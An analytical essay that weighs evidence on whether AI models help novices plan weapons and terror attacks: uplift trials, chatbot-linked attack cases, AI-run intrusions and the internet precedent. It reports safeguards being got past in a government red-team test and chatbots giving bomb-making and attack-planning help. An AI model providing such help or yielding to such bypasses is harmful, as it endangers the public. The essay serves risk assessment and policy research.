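OpenAI's recent ratings are judgements about risk, and they also give no figure for how much better a novice does with a model than with a search engine. In its *ChatGPT agent* system card, OpenAI treated the model as "High" risk for biology and chemistry, a level it defines as meaningful help to a novice in causing severe biological harm. It said it had no definitive evidence that the model could give such help and was acting as a precaution. GPT-6 Astra, released in 2026, also has a High rating, according to Notebookcheck.

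Most of the public evidence on Google's AI comes from testing the model alone. Google's 2025 safety report on Gemini 3 Pro compared the model with human experts on virology questions. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), part of a comparison of AI companies' safety work, listed no such trial for Google DeepMind, OpenAI or four other developers as of July 2025. The list omits OpenAI's 2024 study, so it evidently covers only more recent models.

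Most of the companies' published figures with a control group therefore come from slightly older Anthropic models:

| Model | Participants | Result against internet-only control |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Groups of 8–10 contractors | Plans scored 2.53 times as high |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Biologists at doctoral level | 1.97 times as high on a written virology task |
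| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | 33 biologists at doctoral level | 0.64 of the available marks, against 0.37 (1.73 times) |

In the Opus 4 trial, people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The AI group used a version of Claude without safeguards, and the consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans, according to the Future of Life Institute. The groups were so small that one or two unusually able participants could shift the average a good deal. Anthropic said it added protections to its strongest models as a precaution, because it could no longer confidently rule out that they would help people with basic scientific training develop such weapons.

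The falling ratios don't mean that newer models help less, because the tasks and participants changed and a ratio depends heavily on how well the control group does. By the logic of the 1/*q* rule, a control group that scores 0.37 limits the ratio to 2.7. For the Opus 4 trial to reach 2.53, its control group must have scored below 40%. Anthropic's Mythos Preview participants gained 27 percentage points, about 43% of the marks that the control group had missed, which is probably more informative than the ratio.

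Marks also make a plan look closer to working than it is. A plan can earn most of the marks and still fail because of one bad step. The graders did not consider even the best Mythos Preview plans fully workable.

### Amazon's test of four kinds of weapon

By far the largest trial of written plans comes from Amazon and is reported in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recruited 527 people to plan chemical, biological, radiological ("dirty bomb") or nuclear attacks. Most had taken at least one relevant college course but had not finished a degree in the subject. Each received a profile of an imaginary attacker that specified a target, a weapon and a budget. The nuclear scenario involved smuggling material across a border, so nobody had to plan how to build a bomb.

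A third of the participants made their plans with an unreleased AI model, and another third used only a search engine. The rest used a search engine on the first day and revised their plans with AI on the second. Sixty-seven experts graded the plans without knowing who had used AI.

Gupta and colleagues called an effect "material" only if it was statistically significant and equal to at least 10% of the marking scale. It also had to appear both when people wrote new plans with AI and when they revised old ones. Only the radiological plans met that standard. The percentages below describe the plans that people made with AI:

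| Weapon | AI instruction rated expert-level | Lowest average estimate of successful delivery | Material uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 69% | 11% | No |
| Biological | 19% | 7% | No |
| Radiological | 68% | 23% | Yes |
| Nuclear | 26% | 8% | No |

In the chemical trial, experts thought the AI taught at the level of an experienced instructor in more than two-thirds of cases, but people who used it did not write materially better plans than people who used a search engine. Testing only the AI's answers, without a control group, would have suggested a large effect. Either the control group found instructions that were good enough, or something other than instructions limited the quality of the plans.

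"No material uplift" can still mean some uplift. The non-scientific parts of chemical plans improved when people revised them with AI, though not by enough to meet the standard. But no group spent a second day revising its plans without AI, so some of the improvement may have come from the extra day.

The experts' estimates of success deserve less trust than the differences between groups. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that these estimates are projections, and specialists in Lugar's survey overestimated the risk of such attacks. If markers are equally generous to both groups, their generosity has little effect on the difference between them. Amazon also chose the standard and tested its own model. It retrained the model after the radiological result, and a repeat test found no material uplift.

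### Biology questions at a computer

The biggest reported effect comes from a trial that used questions with known answers. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave people with little or no laboratory experience eight sets of difficult biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. The 95% confidence interval runs from 2.63 to 6.87, so chance alone is very unlikely to explain the difference.

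Novices using AI also beat experts on three of the four tests for which the researchers had expert scores. The experts could search the internet but had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices had ample time, so some of the novices' advantage may have come from the extra time.

The 4.16 figure probably makes the effect sound larger than it was. The paper describes a roughly fourfold improvement, on a test about human pathogens, as the most extreme result for any single test. An average shouldn't exceed the largest result in it, so the 4.16 may be a ratio of odds rather than percentages, like the ratios in the study of British terrorists. If so, someone who would have got 20% of the questions right without AI would get about 51% right with it, roughly two and a half times as many.

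The sample was also small for such a broad claim. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy answered the written questions, alternating between working with and without AI. Another 47 people with scientific or engineering backgrounds did the programming tasks, usually one each. Some participants had experience testing AI models, so they may have used them better than most people would.

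AI models working alone often outscored the novices who were using them. Someone can do well on a test like this by copying the AI's answer without understanding it, and laboratory work requires more than correct answers. The result is still worrying for any step that consists mainly of getting the right answer, and 89.6% of participants said they had little difficulty getting sensitive information from the models despite the safeguards.

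### Eight weeks in a laboratory

In the summer of 2025, the research group Active Site ran the largest laboratory trial, described in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). Active Site randomly divided 153 people, mostly undergraduates with almost no laboratory experience, into two groups. Each participant worked alone for eight weeks on five tasks that together resembled building a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus they were trying to make was harmless.

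Participants received goals and safety training, but had to work out the methods themselves and choose the right supplies from a list that included irrelevant ones. The AI group could use the best models then available from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety filters turned off. The researchers blocked AI tools for the control group. Staff judged the samples without knowing which group they came from.

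The main measure was whether a person completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

| Outcome | AI and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Grew cells successfully | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Grew cells successfully, among regular attenders | 79.7% | 62.5% |

AI users did slightly worse on the main measure, by one person. Hong and colleagues found no statistically significant difference on any single task among all participants. Among people who attended regularly, the difference in growing cells was significant, and AI users reached that goal about six days sooner on average. AI users were also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate and final steps the researchers tracked.

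Only nine people completed the core tasks, so the main comparison provides little information. The researchers therefore combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42. Given the data and the model's assumptions, there is a 95% chance that the true figure is between 0.74 and 2.62 (the 95% credible interval).

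If 20% of novices complete a task using only the internet, the best estimate is that 28% would complete it with AI, with a range of 15% to 52%. That wide range includes a modest loss from bad advice, no effect, and more than a doubling. The estimated probability that AI helps is 85.5%. The upper limit makes a fivefold or tenfold gain on the average task unlikely for novices using those AI models, but it doesn't rule out a bigger gain on one unusually difficult task.

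The statistical model's direct estimate was that AI multiplied the share of people who completed all three core tasks by 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35). If AI had multiplied the pass rate of each task by 1.42, and the gains were independent, that figure would have been about 2.9. The data therefore show little sign that the gains compounded.

The trial was also too small to reliably detect an effect that many people would consider important. Its planners had assumed that 18.8% of the control group and 40.4% of the AI group would complete the core tasks, while specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. Far fewer people succeeded in both groups, so the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It therefore doesn't show that AI gives no help in the laboratory.

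The other published laboratory trial is far smaller. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), Romero-Severson and colleagues had ten novices try to get bacteria to make a human protein. AI users seemed to do somewhat better, but the difference was not statistically significant. With only ten people, a difference would have to be very large to be significant. If five had AI and five did not, for example, even four successes against one could be due to chance.

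### Missing skill or wrong advice

Novices' lack of tacit knowledge is the obvious explanation for the gap between results at the computer and in the laboratory. Both groups in Hong and colleagues' trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, perhaps because a video shows what a technique looks like. Over the eight weeks, participants with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

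But the results for separate tasks don't fit this explanation very well. Growing cells depends heavily on careful handling and a trained eye, and the researchers had expected novices to struggle with it. More than half of the control group succeeded, and AI helped most with this task. Assembling DNA partly involves choosing the right pieces at a computer. AI users were ahead on that task until the last step, but a slightly smaller share of them finished it than of the control group.

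*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, an analysis by Rodriguez, Mak and Admans that SecureBio and RAND published in November 2026, re-examined the AI group's conversations and notebooks. The original paper counted 56 of the 60 AI users who requested materials as having asked for the right pieces of DNA, but many of them had also asked for wrong ones and then used those in their experiments. Because only 12 of the 56 completed the task, the original count had made laboratory skill look like the main obstacle.

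By the new count, 33 people used the right pieces, and 29 of them also used a suitable method. Only those 29 could have succeeded, and 12 did, so the pass rate for the hands-on work was 41% instead of 21%. The AI had often given people wrong advice, which novices could not easily notice.

The 41% success rate is probably too high for novices in general, because people who spotted bad advice or asked better questions may also have been better in the laboratory. Rodriguez and colleagues accept that the others might have failed anyway. If all 60 had started with the right pieces and method, and 41% had succeeded, the number of successes would have risen from 12 to about 25. Better advice on this one choice could therefore have added at most about 13 successes, unless it also improved the hands-on work.

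Wrong advice is easier to fix than missing skill. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes the team found and cope better with badly worded questions. Repeating the trial with current models might well show a larger effect, but nobody appears to have published such a repeat. Better advice would not have removed the difficulty of the hands-on work, since the 29 people with workable materials still produced only 12 successes.

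Scoring also widens the gap. Test-takers get credit for each correct answer, but someone in the laboratory has to get a long series of steps right, and one mistake can leave them with nothing. Specialists write the test questions and include the relevant technical details, while a novice at a laboratory bench has to work out what is wrong before asking about it. The two estimates, 4.16 and 1.42, are also closer than they look. The interval for the first goes down to 2.63 and the interval for the second goes up to 2.62, and converting a ratio of odds into percentages would bring the estimates closer.

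### What the trials leave out

The trials cover only some of the steps in an attack. Hong and colleagues provided a working laboratory and all the supplies, and nobody had to hide what they were doing. Help with getting materials and avoiding detection might matter as much as help in the laboratory, but the only evidence about that kind of help comes from written plans. The harmless virus is also an imperfect substitute for a dangerous one, which could be easier or harder to make and would put the novice at risk.

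Participants had no wish to hurt anyone. Hong and colleagues paid their participants by the hour, with a bonus for completing the study, and did not let them study outside the sessions. The 39 four-hour sessions add up to about four weeks of full-time work. A determined attacker could spend years on the problem, as Aum Shinrikyo did, and try again after each failure. More time would probably raise the success rate with or without AI, but the trials can't show which group would benefit more from the extra time.

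Several trials also removed the AI's safeguards. That is the right choice for measuring what a model can do, but the results may overstate how much help a member of the public would get. For example, Anthropic released its June 2026 model in two forms. The one for general use, Claude Fable 5, has additional safeguards that block high-risk biology tasks.

Models also change faster than researchers can test them. Hong and colleagues finished their trial in August 2025 and published it in February 2026. Participants in Zhang and colleagues' study used models from roughly the same period. By late 2026, companies had released several newer generations, so it is better to treat the figures as measurements of mid-2025 models than as estimates for current ones.

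The biggest gap in the evidence is whether AI helps trained biologists do laboratory work. Nobody had published a controlled trial of this by mid-2026, and none appears to have come out since. The trials of Claude Opus 4.5 and Mythos Preview involved biologists but covered only written work.

Trained people may benefit more than novices because they already have much of the practical skill that AI struggles to supply and are better at noticing mistakes. Reviewers of Claude Mythos 5.1 found errors of scale and guessed quantities. Anthropic observed that people who knew how to challenge the model caught such errors more often, while others carried them forward. Experts also gained more than students in OpenAI's 2024 trial, though that difference could be due to chance.

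On the other hand, trained people have less room to improve. Righetti estimates that perfect help could multiply the success rate of biologists with doctorates by at most five, and that of people without a science or engineering degree by up to a thousand. Bad advice can also mislead trained people. In a small study by Kevin Esvelt (2025), biologists with graduate training assessed an unfamiliar biological hazard slightly less well with AI than without it, partly because the AI gave them false information. The difference was not statistically significant. To settle the question, researchers would need harmless laboratory tasks that trained biologists often fail without AI.

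## Attacks in which AI models were used

Since the start of 2025, police in several countries have found chatbot conversations in the records of people who, unlike the volunteers in the uplift trials, meant to do harm. Researchers have begun to collect these cases.

The International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT), a research institute in The Hague, published a review of terrorist and extremist plots that involved generative AI in October 2026. ICCT's *“Tell me how to make a bomb” Terrorist use of conversational AI* counts at least eleven such plots in Europe and North America since January 2025, and analyses twelve. It focuses on attack planning and leaves out propaganda. ICCT thinks AI is "quickly becoming a key feature in terrorist activities".

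Eleven plots in 22 months are good evidence that plotters use chatbots, but much weaker evidence that the chatbots helped. Almost nothing is publicly known about some of the cases. In August 2026, for example, Canadian police arrested a Montreal teenager on suspicion of planning a school attack. They alleged that the teenager had used AI in the planning, but have not released details.

Three British security scholars, Glazzard, McIlhatton and Martin, are more doubtful in *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats* (2026). They accept that terrorists use AI. They think it speeds up tasks such as researching a target, but they find little evidence that it lets attackers do anything they couldn't do before.

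Individual cases can help settle this if they show what the attacker asked, what he could already do, and whether a search engine would have helped him just as much. It also matters who says that AI was involved, because a police file and a lawsuit are not equally reliable.

### Las Vegas, Palm Springs and Manhattan

On 1 January 2025 Matthew Livelsberger, a serving American special forces soldier, shot himself outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas in a Tesla Cybertruck he had packed with fireworks. The truck blew up moments later. The explosion slightly injured seven people and did almost no damage to the hotel, according to Fortune (2025).

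Police found that Livelsberger had asked ChatGPT about explosives and ammunition, and about whether fireworks were legal in Arizona, Michigan Public (2025) reported. Sheriff Kevin McMahill called the use of AI a "game-changer" and said it was the first case he knew of in the United States in which ChatGPT had helped someone build a particular device. OpenAI said the chatbot had given Livelsberger information already public on the internet, along with warnings, according to Police1, a news site for police officers.

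Both statements can be true, since a chatbot can help someone who would have managed just as well with a search engine. OpenAI has an interest in saying so, but the questions police described look like ordinary searches. Special forces soldiers also usually get some training with explosives. McMahill thought Livelsberger had probably planned something more destructive and that the truck's steel sides absorbed much of the blast. If he was right, neither the army nor ChatGPT had taught Livelsberger to build an effective bomb.

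On 17 May 2025 Guy Bartkus, who believed that nobody should be born without their consent, blew up his car at a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California. He killed himself, injured others and destroyed the building. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Washington State Man Arrested on Federal Charges Alleging He Provided Material Support*, records from an AI chat application show that he had researched how to make powerful explosions.

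But that conversation took place in January, nearly four months before the attack. Three days after the conversation, Daniel Park came to stay with Bartkus for two weeks. Prosecutors alleged that Park shared Bartkus's beliefs, sent him large amounts of a chemical used in explosives, and ran experiments with him in a garage. The two had met on fringe internet forums and tested explosives in the desert, according to *Washington man supplied chemicals used in California fertility clinic bombing, authorities say*, a bulletin from MCAC, a Maryland intelligence-sharing centre. Investigators found handwritten notes at Park's home containing an explosives recipe similar to the one used in the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing, the Australian newspaper Shepparton News reported. Park died in custody in June 2025, so these allegations were never tested at trial.

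If the allegations are true, Bartkus had a supplier, a partner and months to practise. Written instructions leave these out, and the chatbot did not provide them either. The AI conversation may have answered a question that mattered. But OPB's *Seattle man charged with supplying explosive chemicals to bomber of Palm Springs* (2025) reports that investigators could not conclusively establish what was in the bomb. That makes it hard to say whether Bartkus used anything he learned from the conversation. Park's notes suggest that the pair had another source for much the same information.

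In the Manhattan case, police stopped Michael Gann, a 55-year-old from Long Island, on 5 June 2025 and found a homemade explosive device in his bag. He told them he had wanted to make fireworks and had used AI to learn which chemicals to buy and mix, according to the criminal complaint quoted in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms linked to AI. Prosecutors said he had also kept devices on rooftops in the SoHo neighbourhood and thrown at least one onto subway tracks.

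Choosing and combining the materials is much closer to the hard part of bomb-making than asking about fireworks law. If Gann was telling the truth, AI guided him through it. But the U.S. Department of Justice says that he lied to officers about what he had done with his explosives, so his account is weak evidence. Another summary of the complaint, MCAC's *New York man allegedly made explosives, tossed them from Williamsburg Bridge*, says he learned "online" and doesn't mention AI. KION (2025) reported that he was also running ordinary web searches about bombs and fireworks supplies at about that time.

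Nobody was hurt, and public accounts disagree on whether the devices worked. According to the MCAC summary, the complaint says that Gann set one off near the East River and that the explosion frightened him. *LI man charged with building homemade bombs, placing them on Williamsburg Bridge* (Moore, 2025) reports that none of them exploded.

### Delhi and Tumbler Ridge

A car exploded near the Red Fort in Delhi on 10 November 2025, killing at least a dozen people. It is the deadliest bombing that anyone has linked to a chatbot. *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks* (McElroy, 2026) reports a finding by Tech Against Terrorism, a watchdog that works with the United Nations, that the al-Qaeda-aligned cell had used ChatGPT to research bomb-making. Tech Against Terrorism is a campaigning organisation, so its claim carries less weight than a court's finding would.

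Even if the claim is correct, the cell had other advantages and probably did not lack instructions. Several of the suspects were doctors, who could read technical material. On the day of the explosion, Indian police announced that they had seized almost three tonnes of bomb-making material from the same network. Many plots fail at collecting materials, which this group had already done, and it had enough members to share the reading.

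On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, shot dead eight people, most of them at a school, and then committed suicide. OpenAI disclosed afterwards that it had closed the killer's ChatGPT account in June 2025 because of conversations about violence. Its staff had considered telling the police but decided that the conversations did not show a credible and imminent plan.

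Families of the victims have sued OpenAI, alleging that the company should have warned the police and that ChatGPT helped with the planning. OpenAI's own disclosure supports the claim that it knew of the conversations, on which the first allegation rests, but contains little about the second. ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) reports that, according to authorities, gunmen used AI to plan mass shootings in Florida and Canada, but gives no details of either case.

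A school shooting takes a gun and little technical knowledge, so better instructions could not have helped the killer much. A chatbot could matter more by strengthening someone's wish to kill. The best-known example is Jaswant Singh Chail, who broke into the grounds of Windsor Castle with a crossbow on Christmas Day 2021. He had discussed his plan to kill Queen Elizabeth with a chatbot he treated as his girlfriend. Glazzard and colleagues doubt that chatbots can turn many people into terrorists, because radicalisation depends on a person's relationships and circumstances as well as what they read.

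Chatbots also create a chance to intervene before an attack. In the Tumbler Ridge case, the AI company noticed a dangerous user eight months beforehand, while the publisher of a bomb manual has no way to notice a dangerous reader. Whether this prevents attacks depends on how well the company can distinguish the few dangerous people from the many others who write about violence, and on whether it reports them.

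### Boko Haram

Organised groups have more use for advice than most lone attackers, because they already have weapons and people who know how to use them. Antonia Juelich, a researcher at Cambridge, asked former members of Boko Haram and its rival, Islamic State West Africa Province, how they had used AI. Her study, published in July 2026, drew on 57 interviews with 27 people, according to Ingram's *The Handler Was the App*.

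The former fighters told Juelich that they had used chatbots heavily. According to ICCT's summary, they tried to make their explosives more powerful and to improve their tactics. One commander described asking for help with a motorcycle jump from a film so that his men could get over the trenches around a base. Eighteen fighters died in training and eight made the jump, according to The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning*. Ingram adds that they then captured the base.

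The chatbot may well have helped turn the idea for the jump, which came from a film, into a method. The group still had to learn the jump by practice, with losses that few organisations would accept. Juelich found that the group's use of AI remained conventional, although some members said it had once considered weapons that could kill very large numbers of people.

The interviews record recollections and could not measure how the same attacks would have gone without AI. But at least one jihadist movement evidently thought it had an operational need for generative AI. This counts against a sceptical argument that Glazzard and colleagues cite from the terrorism scholar Thomas Hegghammer, who observed that jihadists did not seem to be using the technology because they had no operational need for it.

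### A government test of four chatbots

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, tested in spring 2026 whether popular chatbots would help plan an attack. Its report *Artificial Intelligence*, released that November, covers ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. Two produced plans for a bombing meant to kill many people. The other two planned attacks on the electricity grid, one with a drone and one with firearms. Each plan took less than 12 hours.

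The chatbots' safeguards refused requests, removed information or suspended accounts, but the investigators got round them with well-known techniques. GAO checked the plans by doing its own research, carrying out surveillance and interviewing experts, including the commander of a big-city bomb squad, according to ABC News. All four companies told GAO that they had improved their safeguards since the test.

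GAO ran the test only once on each chatbot. Succeeding in all four tries shows that the safeguards were unreliable, but a method that works only half the time would do the same in about one of every sixteen sets of four tries. GAO also cautions that the time needed would vary with the topic and the user's experience.

Other tests support the same conclusion. Tech Against Terrorism (2026) said that many models gave meaningful help in response to simple, single questions. It sent more than 2,300 requests to 27 models, and 32% of the requests produced usable information, according to the German broadcaster DW. In October, the watchdog reported that three in five models had failed its test, according to CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations*.

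All of these tests measure what a chatbot will say. GAO found that the information was not new, but that the chatbots assembled it in hours instead of weeks or months. GAO describes no group that did the same task with a search engine, so the time saving was judged rather than measured.

A sound plan covers only the early steps of an attack, choosing a weapon and finding instructions. GAO's investigators did not have to buy materials under a false pretext, make a device that worked, or stay calm enough to deliver it. They could also stop at any point without going to prison. Najibullah Zazi had notes and training from al-Qaeda but still got stuck making the explosives.

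A chatbot could still make a real difference at one early step, choosing a recipe. Michael Kenney's adviser estimated that a novice who picks an online bomb recipe at random has at most a one-in-five chance of getting a sound one. A chatbot that reliably picked a sound one would make that novice at least five times as likely to start with instructions that could work. GAO's checks suggest the chatbots can do this at least sometimes. The gain would be smaller for a novice who can try several recipes or ask someone who knows. Wrong advice from the AI would reduce it further, as it did in Active Site's laboratory trial.

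### Computer intrusions

In a computer intrusion, AI can carry out the attack as well as advise on it. An AI agent (a model that can use software and work through a task by itself) can find a way into a network, write the code and sort through stolen files, because all of this work happens on a computer. The evidence is also better, because the model's developer often has a record of the whole operation.

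Anthropic described two cases in detail in 2025. In August it reported that a criminal had used its coding tool to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including hospitals and emergency services, and to demand ransoms that sometimes exceeded $500,000. In November it reported that a group it believed to be working for the Chinese state had used the same tool to target about thirty organisations. Anthropic estimated that the AI had done 80% to 90% of the work. People stepped in at only a few decision points in each intrusion.

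The attackers in the second operation broke into only a small number of their targets. The AI sometimes made up passwords or presented public information as a secret it had discovered, so the attackers had to check its results. Some outside security researchers complained that Anthropic had published too little technical detail for anyone to verify its account.

Later reports describe the same trend. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) says that attackers used AI in the last quarter of 2025 to research targets, deceive people and write malware faster. In June 2026 a witness told the House Committee on Homeland Security (2026) that a group with suspected links to China had used AI agents against technology companies in Asia. ABC News reported an FBI warning that intruders had automated their work with an open-source AI tool. Attackers can run such tools on their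 own machines, where no AI company monitors their use, so the published cases probably understate the total.

Far less is known about harm. One criminal extorted seventeen organisations with the help of AI, but nobody has shown how many of them the criminal could have broken into without it. Google's report describes gains in attackers' productivity but does not estimate any extra damage. Glazzard and colleagues, who regard cyberattacks by states and criminals as a bigger AI risk than terrorism, say that AI has not yet significantly disrupted the business of cybercrime.

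AI probably increases intrusions mainly by letting each attacker make more attempts. One person can aim an agent at thirty companies at once and profit even if only two or three attempts succeed, whereas a bomber usually gets one attempt. Intrusions and bombings also involve different people. Glazzard and colleagues know of no destructive cyberattack that anyone can confidently attribute to a terrorist organisation, although American presidents have warned of one since at least 2009. So the intrusions show that AI can do harmful technical work, but they are a poor guide to how many bombings AI will cause.

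### A billion users and a few plotters

More than a billion people now use AI, and they ask it about recipes, homework and medical symptoms. Some of them will commit crimes. An attacker who looks everything up with a chatbot will probably look up his attack there too, and the police will find the record even if the chatbot's answers made no difference to what he did.

Broekaert and Webber (2025), in *AI Use in Terrorist Plots and Attacks Surges in 2025*, set the year's cases beside the record speed at which ChatGPT had spread. An invented example shows how the spread of chatbots could produce a surge with no help from the chatbots at all. Suppose that 50 plots come to light every year, and that plotters are exactly as likely as anyone else to take a practical question to a chatbot:

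| Year | Share of people who ask chatbots practical questions | Plots with a chatbot record, if chatbots add nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 5 |
| 2 | 30% | 15 |
| 3 | 60% | 30 |

The number of AI-linked plots rises sixfold while the total number of plots stays the same, so counting AI-linked plots doesn't show whether AI led to more of them. The Justice Department's 1997 list of bombers who owned downloaded texts and claims about *Inspire* had the same weakness.

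Changes in police work and news coverage can add to the apparent rise. Detectives now know to ask for chatbot histories, and reporters know that a mention of ChatGPT makes a case more newsworthy. A suspect may also find it useful to claim that a chatbot gave him the idea. Cases can also be missed, because an attacker can delete his history or run a model on his own computer, and police do not publish everything they find.

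Most plotters are young men, who use chatbots more than the average person, so plotters should be compared with other people of the same age and sex rather than with the general public. Even if plotters used chatbots more than that group, the reason might be that anyone with a complicated project looks for information.

### Evidence that would show an effect

Chat records could provide the detailed timelines that Gill and colleagues lacked, because every question in them is dated. If a plotter fails at a step for three weeks, gets an answer from a chatbot and succeeds the next day, the answer probably mattered, especially if he had already searched the web without success. No published account of the five main cases contains such a sequence.

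AI companies could also count would-be attackers who don't appear in police files. Anthropic disclosed in September 2026 that users in Yemen had tried and failed to build missiles with its model's help, according to ABC News. Such failures would normally leave no public trace. With enough of these records, researchers could estimate what share of people who intend harm get stuck, and at which step. The 1/*q* rule requires this figure. However, the companies would have to distinguish serious users from novelists, students and the curious, and sharing private conversations with researchers raises obvious objections.

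Changes in safeguards could serve as natural experiments, because a company usually tightens its rules on a known date for everyone who uses the product. If chatbot advice had been helping, more of that product's users should get stuck after the change, with no similar increase among users of other products. But people can switch to another chatbot when one refuses, which would hide part of the effect.

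Attack statistics would also change if AI were making novices more competent. As with know-how from the internet, difficult attacks should become more common relative to simple ones, a larger share of bombs should work, and more of the people who build working bombs should have neither training nor an experienced partner.

Some of the evidence may never become public. According to ASIS International's 2026 summary of the *International AI Safety Report*, researchers who study how AI could assist weapons development risk breaking national security laws or weapons treaties, and governments often classify the relevant data.

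Attacks are also so rare that random variation would hide even a large effect of AI for years. Suppose AI doubled the share of novices' bombs that work, from 20% to 40%. Researchers would need about 80 attempts with AI and 80 without it to have a good chance of detecting the difference. ICCT's count comes to six AI-linked plots a year. At that rate, even if every plot were a novice's attempt to set off a bomb, it would take about thirteen years to collect just the 80 attempts with AI.

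## Does the internet's record predict the effect of AI?

Attack statistics may take more than a decade to show whether AI makes novices more dangerous. Until then, forecasts have to rely on precedent. The closest precedent is the internet, the most recent technology to put dangerous information within almost everyone's reach.

### The argument from history

Set out in premises, the argument runs like this:

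1. The internet gave far more people access to dangerous information.
2. Violence did not rise in proportion.
3. So a lack of information was not what stopped most would-be attackers.
4. AI mainly supplies information.
5. So AI will add little violence.

Few people defend the whole argument in print, but many defend part of it. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) reviewed the research on biological weapons and concluded that the AI models of the time posed no immediate risk. According to an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, people with above-average search skills could already find much, if not all, of what a chatbot would tell them. The article didn't dismiss the danger, but noted that no deliberate use of disease has had a major effect on a conflict. Olvera writes that someone who set out to build a biological weapon would first notice that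 finding instructions isn't the hard part.

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who described the Soviet factory at Stepnogorsk, comes closest to making the full argument. In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, she points out that since the 1980s people have repeatedly expected new technologies to let the untrained make biological weapons. She concludes from past programmes that the main obstacles were skill and organisation, and that better access to technology did not remove them.

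Peppin and colleagues also found that many of the studies were speculative or had weak methods, so their conclusion partly reflects a lack of good evidence. The models they considered are now at least two years old.

In an early study on the other side, *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access*, Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues (2023) held a hackathon in which participants asked an AI model openly malicious questions about a historical pandemic virus. They used two versions of a model that anyone could download, one with its safeguards trained away. Gopal and colleagues concluded that releasing more capable models in this way would spread the ability to acquire biological weapons, however good the safeguards. But no group used only a search engine, so the hackathon couldn't show how much the model added to what people could already find on the web.

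### The marginal-risk test

In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) proposed a test of marginal risk that requires the missing comparison. They designed it for open-weight models, whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) anyone can download. Marginal risk is the risk a technology creates for society beyond what existing technologies, such as web search, already create. It is broader than marginal uplift because it also accounts for society's defences.

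An assessment has six steps. It describes the threat, including who the attackers are and what resources they have, the risk that existed before the models, and the defences already in place. It then presents evidence of added risk, considers how easily society could defend against that risk, and states its uncertainties and assumptions. When Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse, six had left something out. They stressed that these omissions did not make the studies wrong, only insufficient to show an added risk.

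When they applied the test to automated searches for software flaws, they judged the marginal risk low, because attackers had used such tools for years and defenders could use AI for the same purpose. They judged the marginal risk of fake sexual images of real people to be considerable. Photo-editing software had long made such images possible, but the new models could learn a particular person's appearance, ran on an ordinary laptop and took little skill to use. People were already suffering from the results. Someone reasoning from the history of photo-editing software would probably have missed this added risk.

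The test has limits, some of which Kapoor and colleagues point out. It does not weigh a model's benefits against its risks, and it can't cover dangers that nobody has thought of. It can also miss how small increases add up if assessors compare each new model only with what people already have, including last year's model. Five models that each raise the success rate by a fifth would together multiply it by about 2.5. Assessors would catch this if they also compared each model with a fixed baseline, such as the web without any AI.

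According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), most evaluations still do not systematically compare models with a baseline of existing tools. It also warns that a comparison at release does not establish how much harm could follow, because users can weaken a model's protections by training it further.

### Which step the internet made easier

The first premise, that the internet gave far more people access to dangerous information, is true of bomb recipes but disputed for biological weapons. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes that a Google search could never supply everything an attacker needed, because certain key steps and much of the practical know-how were missing. Olvera thinks that published protocols exist for most of the relevant techniques. Both may be right, since Olvera's claim does not cover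 every technique. But if important pieces were missing from the web, thirty years of web access did not test what happens when people can get them.

The second premise, about violence, holds for American bombings, although the figures are also consistent with an increase of about a quarter. It fails for thefts of Kias and for computer attacks after the leaks of 2016 and 2017.

For bombs, it is reasonable to infer from these premises that information was not what stopped most attackers. If so, the pass rate for finding instructions was already high, and the 1/*q* rule allows only a small increase. The flat record fits that prediction, but we can't use it to predict what would happen if something made a harder step easier.

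The historical evidence can therefore support either side. If getting instructions was not the step that held people back, another step was, and the stronger the evidence for this, the more a tool could add to the harm by making that step easier.

A tool might also ease several steps at once. Many of the experts Righetti interviewed about biological weapons said that no single step blocks every attempt. They described several imperfect barriers, like slices of Swiss cheese whose holes rarely line up. The web mostly affected one barrier, so the argument from history depends on whether AI also mostly affects one.

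### Does AI only supply information?

A web page gives every reader the same text, so a reader who gets stuck has to look for another page. A chatbot can ask what went wrong and suggest a fix. Amodei says he worries less about any fixed body of knowledge than about a model that could guide someone of average ability through a long process, much as technical support staff help a customer who doesn't understand computers.

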